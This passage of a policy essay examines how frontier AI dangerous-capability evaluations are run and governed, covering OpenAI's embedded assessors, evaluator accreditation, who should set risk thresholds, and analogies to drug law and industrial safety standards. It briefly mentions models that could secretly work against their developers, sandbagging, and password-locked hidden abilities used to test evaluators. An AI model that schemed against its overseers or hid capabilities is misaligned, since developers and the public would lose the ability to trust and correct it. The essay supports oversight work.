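OpenAI followed a month later, on 16 November, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with staff, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

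OpenAI restricts its assessors more than Anthropic restricts METR. Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, but the company can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and chooses which staff Apollo may interview. If other employees approach Apollo's assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before any substantive conversation (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI has conceded that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, concludes that the programme is not truly independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,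 praises OpenAI's choice of partners and its willingness to act without compulsion, but thinks it has not kept Altman's promise of employee-level access.

OpenAI replies that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Even a limited pilot is better than four days with a model. But staff are often the best source on what a company's own tests have missed, and some may now hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

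Publication could also come too late to affect a decision. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay makes sense for a jailbreak that criminals could copy, but less sense for a finding that a model has passed a capability threshold, because the developer could release the model before anyone outside had read the finding.

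Most of the work OpenAI has announced concerns how its models behave and how well it monitors them. None of the four assessors has the stated task of checking whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Apollo's work could still help detect sandbagging, and access to training data could help all four spot contaminated tests, but OpenAI still decides whether a model is High or Critical.

### Registers, accreditation and a clearinghouse

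Reformers outside the companies want to change who qualifies as an evaluator, who pays evaluators and who chooses them. The mildest of these reforms is a public register. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that creates a register of AI evaluators, and another that sets standards for "independent verification organizations". A register makes it easier to find evaluators and see who they are, but a developer can still choose the most lenient evaluator on it.

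Accreditation goes further, because an outside body checks an evaluator's competence before the evaluator may do the work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes combining accreditation with a common fund run by an independent nonprofit. Evaluators would need good internal security and a record of testing models, and would use approved methods. Pooling the money makes an evaluator less likely to lose a client over a harsh report. Anthropic has endorsed pooling, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

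The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers could then no longer choose an auditor for a favourable report, and auditors would have less reason to please developers because the clearinghouse would assign their next audit. The Federation prefers government oversight of private auditors to testing by a government agency, partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to erode the agencies' independence.

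The opt-in fee looks like the weak point because a developer that expects a bad report may not join, and one that gets a bad report may leave. The clearinghouse would need to make membership worth keeping, such as through easier access to government contracts or insurance. Assigning auditors also doesn't give them access to the model. A randomly assigned auditor would be independent, but its evaluation would not be very accurate if it had only four days with the model.

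Accreditation could also fix weak methods in place. If Reuel is right about the state of the science, an accrediting body would have to choose among methods that nobody has properly validated. Evaluators would then have reason to stick to the approved methods, because they might lose their status by using a new one, and a developer could point to an accredited pass as proof of safety. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, makes the related point that organisations tend to do the minimum when they carry out an assessment only to meet a legal duty.

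Supporters reply that the rules can leave room for change. The Tech Policy Press plan would let the approved methods evolve with the technology. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, proposes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that governments set the safety outcomes and leave the methods to the verifiers. Its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* argues that competition between verifiers will then improve evaluations. That could happen if customers wanted the most accurate test, but developers may prefer the easiest one to pass, as the sellers of bonds did. For competition to work, someone other than the developer must judge the verifiers' quality.

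An accrediting body could do this by testing the evaluators. It could regularly send each evaluator a batch of models, some with a harmless ability locked behind a password, and withdraw accreditation from evaluators that missed too many of the hidden abilities. Evaluators could use any method they liked, and would have to improve their methods as the hidden abilities became harder to find. The body would still need other experts to judge whether an evaluator's tasks resembled real attacks.

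## Arguments over who should decide

An accrediting body that tests evaluators with locked models still has to decide how many abilities an evaluator can miss and still pass. Whoever sets that limit also decides how much risk other people will bear. Developers, regulators and evaluators each have an argument for why they should set it.

### The case for developers

The argument for letting developers decide is that they know more about their models than anyone else, so they should make the fewest mistakes, and that they can be sued if a model causes harm, so they have reason to be careful.

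The first premise is only partly true because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, the relevant knowledge is split between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how customers use them. Governments have intelligence on society's weak points and on the number, capabilities and aims of malicious actors. A developer can measure how often its model takes over a simulated network, but it has to guess how many people would try this on a real one. Even someone with all of this knowledge would still have to judge how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm.

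The second premise would answer this objection if liability worked perfectly. A developer that had to pay for all the harm from a wrongly cleared model would choose the same cut-off as the public. In practice, victims would have to prove that the model made the attack possible, and the law usually requires more than causation before it holds anyone responsible. The developer would also need enough money to pay. If an attack causes $500 billion of damage, the developer can pay $50 billion before it goes bankrupt, and victims win half the time, the developer expects to pay a twentieth of the damage. In the invented example, this raises the developer's preferred cut-off from 1% to about 17%, and an evaluation that caught only 27% of dangerous models would be good enough for the developer.

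Compulsory insurance could close some of this gap, but insurers would have no record of past catastrophes from which to calculate premiums. The argument for letting developers decide is much stronger for capabilities whose worst outcome they could afford to pay for, such as writing slightly more convincing spam. In those cases, letting them decide is quick and probably does little harm.

### The case for regulators

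If an attacker uses a model to shut down a hospital, the patients suffer although they never used the model or agreed to the risk. Someone has to decide on their behalf, and a public authority has the best claim to do so. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, and that they have better incentives than companies when the harm falls on outsiders. Raman and colleagues also think that industry should not set these limits alone. They cite a 2024 survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set thresholds for intolerable risk. However, third parties need not be regulators, and expert support doesn't make an authority legitimate.

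A public authority can also express preferences that no test would reveal. The Dutch nuclear threshold limits the probability of an accident that kills ten people to one in 100,000 per year. The limit is one in 10 million for an accident that kills 100 and one in a billion for one that kills 1,000, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times less likely. Many people share this aversion to large accidents, but an engineer could not learn from studying reactors whether it is right.

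One weakness of the argument is that national regulators answer only to their own citizens, while attackers can use a model anywhere. Raman and colleagues observe that infrastructure damage that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic in a poorer one. People in poorer countries did not elect the authorities in Washington or Brussels. If consent is what matters, the argument supports international limits more than national ones.

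Regulators also have biased incentives. The public will blame a regulator if someone uses a model it cleared in an attack, but hardly anyone will notice if defenders could have stopped an attack with a model it restricted. A regulator may therefore set its cut-off too low, just as a developer may set its own too high.

Public authorities also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year across industries and countries. Some variation makes sense because the benefits differ. But most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and few have weighed costs and benefits systematically. A regulator's limit may be no better reasoned than a company's, though voters can at least find out who chose it and press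 for a different one.

### Has industry taken over a public decision?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the more serious charge that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over life-and-death decisions that belong to democratic institutions. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the AI industry, and write mainly about military uses and critical infrastructure.

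Their argument relies on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should only quantify a risk, and society's representatives should decide whether to accept it. He saw it as a sign of an autocratic society when experts also make the decision.

The charge is largely correct about who writes the thresholds today. But "taken over" suggests that somebody else was doing the job, and Khlaaf and Myers West themselves complain that no public body has agreed on a tolerable level of risk from AI. In California, an elected legislature considered the matter and left the thresholds to developers, which was a democratic decision even if it was a poor one.

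Starr's own work also shows how hard it is to quantify risk without also recommending how much to accept. He recommended limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Officials still make the decision, but those who have no number of their own may well adopt an expert's.

Khlaaf and Myers West want new bodies in which civil society, legislatures and courts deliberate on how much risk to accept. They concede that setting such limits can take years or decades. Developers release new models every few months, so someone would have to set provisional limits.

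They would not be satisfied with a public body that set a better capability threshold, either. In their view, engineers can judge safety only for a defined use, just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. This argument is persuasive for a model that an army wants to build into a targeting system. It is less persuasive for misuse, because an attacker chooses the use after the release, so an authority that waited for a defined use would have nothing to assess until it was too late.

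### The case for evaluators

Advocates of independent evaluators argue that only such evaluators have both the necessary expertise and no financial stake in a model's release. Developers have the expertise but profit from a release, and regulators often lack the expertise.

Private evaluators are probably not the only bodies that can combine technical expertise with distance from developers. AISI is a government body with its own technical staff, so a state can build both qualities into one institution. Private evaluators are also not fully distant from developers, since many depend on them for access. Their expertise is in measurement, and knowing how to test whether a model can take over a network gives them no special insight into how many attacks a country should tolerate.

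Giving evaluators the final decision could also make them worse at evaluating. An evaluator that had cleared a model would be partly responsible for any harm that followed, so it would have a reason to play down later evidence that it had been wrong. At present, it risks less by publishing such evidence.

Raman and colleagues suggest that a threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. This would limit the influence of whoever picks the evaluator, who has a large say in the result when evaluators would disagree. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that many current thresholds would not meet this condition.

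### Authority that US law already provides

A public body needs authority to set an accuracy standard. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue that US law already provides more authority for evaluating AI than most people realise. Under guidance from the White House budget office, federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI in realistic conditions before they use it, assess its costs and benefits, and have an independent reviewer within the agency look for gaps. They must also keep monitoring it afterwards.

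Federal purchasing rules protect the government's right to test what it buys. Ho and colleagues contrast this with a law school that nearly licensed an AI product under a clause prohibiting any "test or review" of the system. The school got the clause removed at the last minute. A federal agency that accepted such a clause for a high-stakes system would probably have broken the purchasing rules.

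However, these duties cover the AI that the government uses or buys. An agency could refuse to buy a model unless the developer's dangerous-capability evaluations met a stated accuracy standard, and because developers want government contracts, this might improve the tests for everyone. But an agency that buys a model to process benefit claims mainly wants to know whether it processes them correctly. It has little reason to ask how much the same model would help someone attack a power company.

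The authority is also fragile, because most AI-specific rules come from executive guidance that the next administration can rescind. Ho and colleagues describe how the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025 and narrowed its focus to competitiveness, national security and foreign models.

The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 requires agencies to set goals and measure their results, and some learned to choose goals they could reliably meet. The Social Security Administration, for example, aims to cut the processing time for disability claims to 215 days, partly through automation, but its plan contains little information about how accurate the automated tools are. A developer that picks its own accuracy standard has the same temptation to choose an easy target, and so does a regulator that will be judged by the number of evaluations it completes.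 Someone whose performance isn't measured by the standard should therefore set it.

### Dividing the work

Each of the three arguments seems right about part of the decision, so one proposal is to divide it. A public body would decide how much harm and how high a chance of a false negative to tolerate, experts would choose the methods, and developers would supply the evidence.

Koessler and colleagues make a similar proposal, in which regulators would ideally set the risk threshold, and companies could translate it into capability thresholds and look for the cheapest ways to stay within the limit. They think setting the risk threshold requires value judgements, including one about the ratio of false negatives to false positives. Raman and colleagues would have regulators set acceptable levels of harm, researchers and civil society help assess how severe the harms are, and developers prove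 that their models stay below the limit.

In established risk management, organisations also set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage and compare the results with them later, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

The two proposals differ on how strictly the limit should bind. Raman and colleagues hold that no benefit could justify an intolerable risk. Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, and they count benefits when they define the threshold. Raman and colleagues also want regulators to weigh benefits before a risk becomes intolerable, which narrows the difference. But if a limit is absolute, an error in the risk estimate can block a valuable model or admit a dangerous one, and nobody has the discretion to correct it.

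#### A cyber release, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to release a model to the public, and the concern is that unskilled attackers will use it to break into infrastructure companies. All the numbers in this example are invented.

1. The public body decides that a release is unacceptable if it would lead to one or more additional successful attacks a year. It also decides that an evaluation may clear a model exactly at this limit no more than 5% of the time.
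2. Experts estimate that attackers would make ten serious attempts a year with the model. One success a year then corresponds to a success rate of 10%, which becomes the capability threshold. The experts build 61 unrelated simulated networks and decide to clear the model if it takes over no more than two. A model at the threshold would pass this test 4.9% of the time.
3. The developer runs the test under supervision. The model takes over two networks, so the developer may release it.

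The table shows that the 4.9% depends on choices the experts made, even though everyone has kept to their own task and the public body appears to have the accuracy it asked for.

| What changes | Chance of clearing a model that is exactly at the public limit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.9% |
| The experts clear any model whose average score is below 10%, which allows six successes | 59% |
| Real attackers, with better tools, succeed twice as often as the testers | 41% |
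| Attackers make 50 serious attempts a year, so the threshold should have been 2% | 88% |

The second row reflects a choice that Raman and colleagues leave open. They suggest that developers could check whether the average result is below the threshold or whether the top of its confidence interval is. Here, checking the average instead of the top of the interval raises the chance of a miss from about one in 20 to more than one in two. If the public body had set only the tolerable harm, it would have left this choice to the experts without realising how much it mattered. Because it also set the 5% limit, it has ruled out checking only the average.

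The limit does not help with the last two rows, because the experts would still calculate 4.9% and report it honestly. Their calculation assumes that their tools are as good as the attackers' and that their estimate of ten attempts is right. The government may know more than the experts do about the number of attackers, so the public body has to supply evidence as well as values.

Scoring causes a similar problem. Suppose the model's code worked on a third network only after a tester fixed one line. If the experts count this as a success, the model fails the evaluation. Different kinds of judges may also disagree about the same system. Ho and colleagues describe a federal pilot in which people who tried an application rated one of its risks 5.00 out of 10, while expert annotators rated it 3.58. For another application, the annotators gave the higher score, so an agency could not simply correct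 for one group's leniency.

#### Repairing the division

The public body could require the experts to report the verdict under every method they consider defensible. If all the methods gave the same verdict, the experts' conclusion would stand. If they didn't, the public body would choose between them, which in this case would mean deciding whether an attacker could be expected to fix one line of code. This would take time, and experts could still leave out a method that somebody else would have defended. But the people responsible for the consequences would make the choices that matter most.

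To limit motivated reasoning, Koessler and colleagues suggest breaking a risk into steps and asking different people to estimate each one, so that nobody can easily steer the total. For a biological attack, one group might estimate how much a model helps an attacker acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it. For the cyber release, the people who estimate the number of attackers should not know how the model scored. Splitting up the estimates wouldn't correct a mistake that all the groups share.

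The division also makes nobody responsible for estimating how likely a model is to be dangerous before it is tested. This probability tends to rise as models improve, so a fixed limit on the chance of missing a dangerous model becomes less protective. The public body could instead limit the share of cleared models that are dangerous and have the experts revise the permitted chance of a miss for each generation of models.

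### Two standards of evidence in US drug law

US drug law already divides the work in this way, and Congress has set more than one standard of evidence. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company seeking approval for a new drug must provide "substantial evidence" that it works. The Act defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug has the claimed effect. In 1997, Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to accept one such study plus confirmatory evidence.

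During a declared emergency, the FDA may authorise an unapproved product on weaker evidence. It must be "reasonable to believe" that the product "may be effective", and its known and potential benefits must outweigh its known and potential risks. There must also be no adequate, approved and available alternative.

Congress left it to the FDA to put both standards into numbers. In June 2020, FDA guidance on Covid-19 vaccines asked for an estimated efficacy of at least 50%, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%, and companies then ran the trials. For ordinary drugs, the FDA has traditionally expected two successful trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing each trial by luck, it will pass both about once in 1,600 tries.

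Lawmakers could copy the structure. A statute could require strong evidence for a public release but allow weaker evidence for temporary access during a wave of attacks by vetted defenders who have no adequate alternative. The US government did something similar in June 2026 when it let a small group of defenders use Mythos 5 again before Fable 5 returned, but it had no written standard for doing so.

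The comparison is limited because substantial evidence shows that a drug does something, which a trial can show directly, while an evaluator who clears an AI model has to show that it cannot do something. The closer parallel is the Act's safety requirement, under which a company must test a drug by "all methods reasonably applicable". Like the EU's duty to use state-of-the-art elicitation, this requires thorough testing but sets no error rate.

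The risks of a drug also fall mainly on patients who hope to benefit from it and can usually refuse it. The victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model have no such choice, which is a reason to require stronger evidence for AI models than for drugs of similar benefit.

A drug stays the same after its trial, while a model may become more capable when someone gives it better tools. The FDA can also correct a mistake. It authorised hydroxychloroquine for some Covid-19 patients in March 2020 and revoked the authorisation in June, when it no longer thought the drug was likely to work. A weak standard is easier to defend if the authority can reverse its decision, so it would suit models offered through a service much better than models with open weights, which cannot be recalled once released.

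### Failure rates tied to the hazard

Engineers who design automatic safety systems use a more numerical approach. The international standard IEC 61508 ties the reliability required of a system to the hazard it guards against. Suppose a chemical tank would burst once every ten years without protection, and the tolerable rate is once in 20,000 years. An automatic shutdown valve may then fail no more than once in 2,000 times it is needed, or 0.05%. The standard groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels. The table gives each level's failure rates as Khlaaf and Myers West present them, and the number of tests needed to demonstrate the highest rate the level allows.

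| Safety integrity level | Permitted chance of failure when needed | Successful tests in a row needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

The valve therefore needs level 3. If a dangerous-capability evaluation is a safety system too, it fails when it misses a dangerous model. In the invented example, the evaluation for public access may miss up to 3.6% of dangerous models, which is within level 1, and the one for open weights may miss up to 0.36%, which is within level 2. These requirements are modest by the standards of a chemical plant, but evaluators would need about 30 models known to be dangerous to show that a test met even the weakest requirement of level 1.

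A valve manufacturer can test thousands of identical valves and use records of how often earlier ones failed. AI evaluators have no comparable set of dangerous models. Valves also fail mostly at random, while an attacker looks for the conditions under which a safeguard fails and then exploits them repeatedly.

The method also requires engineers to know how often the hazard will occur. Yu and colleagues try to estimate this for chatbots by multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model answers by how common such requests are. The older model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful or toxic ones. Adjusted for how often users make each kind of request, the estimated rates of harmful answers are about one in 90,000 for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hateful or toxic content, a sixfold difference despite similar refusal rates. This calculation is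 sensible for ordinary users, whose behaviour is fairly stable, but it would be unreliable for cyberattacks, because attackers will make more attempts once they learn that a model helps them.

Engineers face part of this problem with software, which doesn't wear out at random as a valve does. A programming error causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. IEC 61508 therefore recommends stricter software design, review and testing techniques at higher levels, rather than relying mainly on measured failure rates, on the assumption that more rigorous work leaves fewer errors. A regulator could treat dangerous-capability evaluations similarly, for instance by requiring fine-tuning and a second independent team for open weights but not for a restricted release. Developers would then know what each form of release requires, but the regulator would still have to find out how many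 dangerous models the required methods miss.
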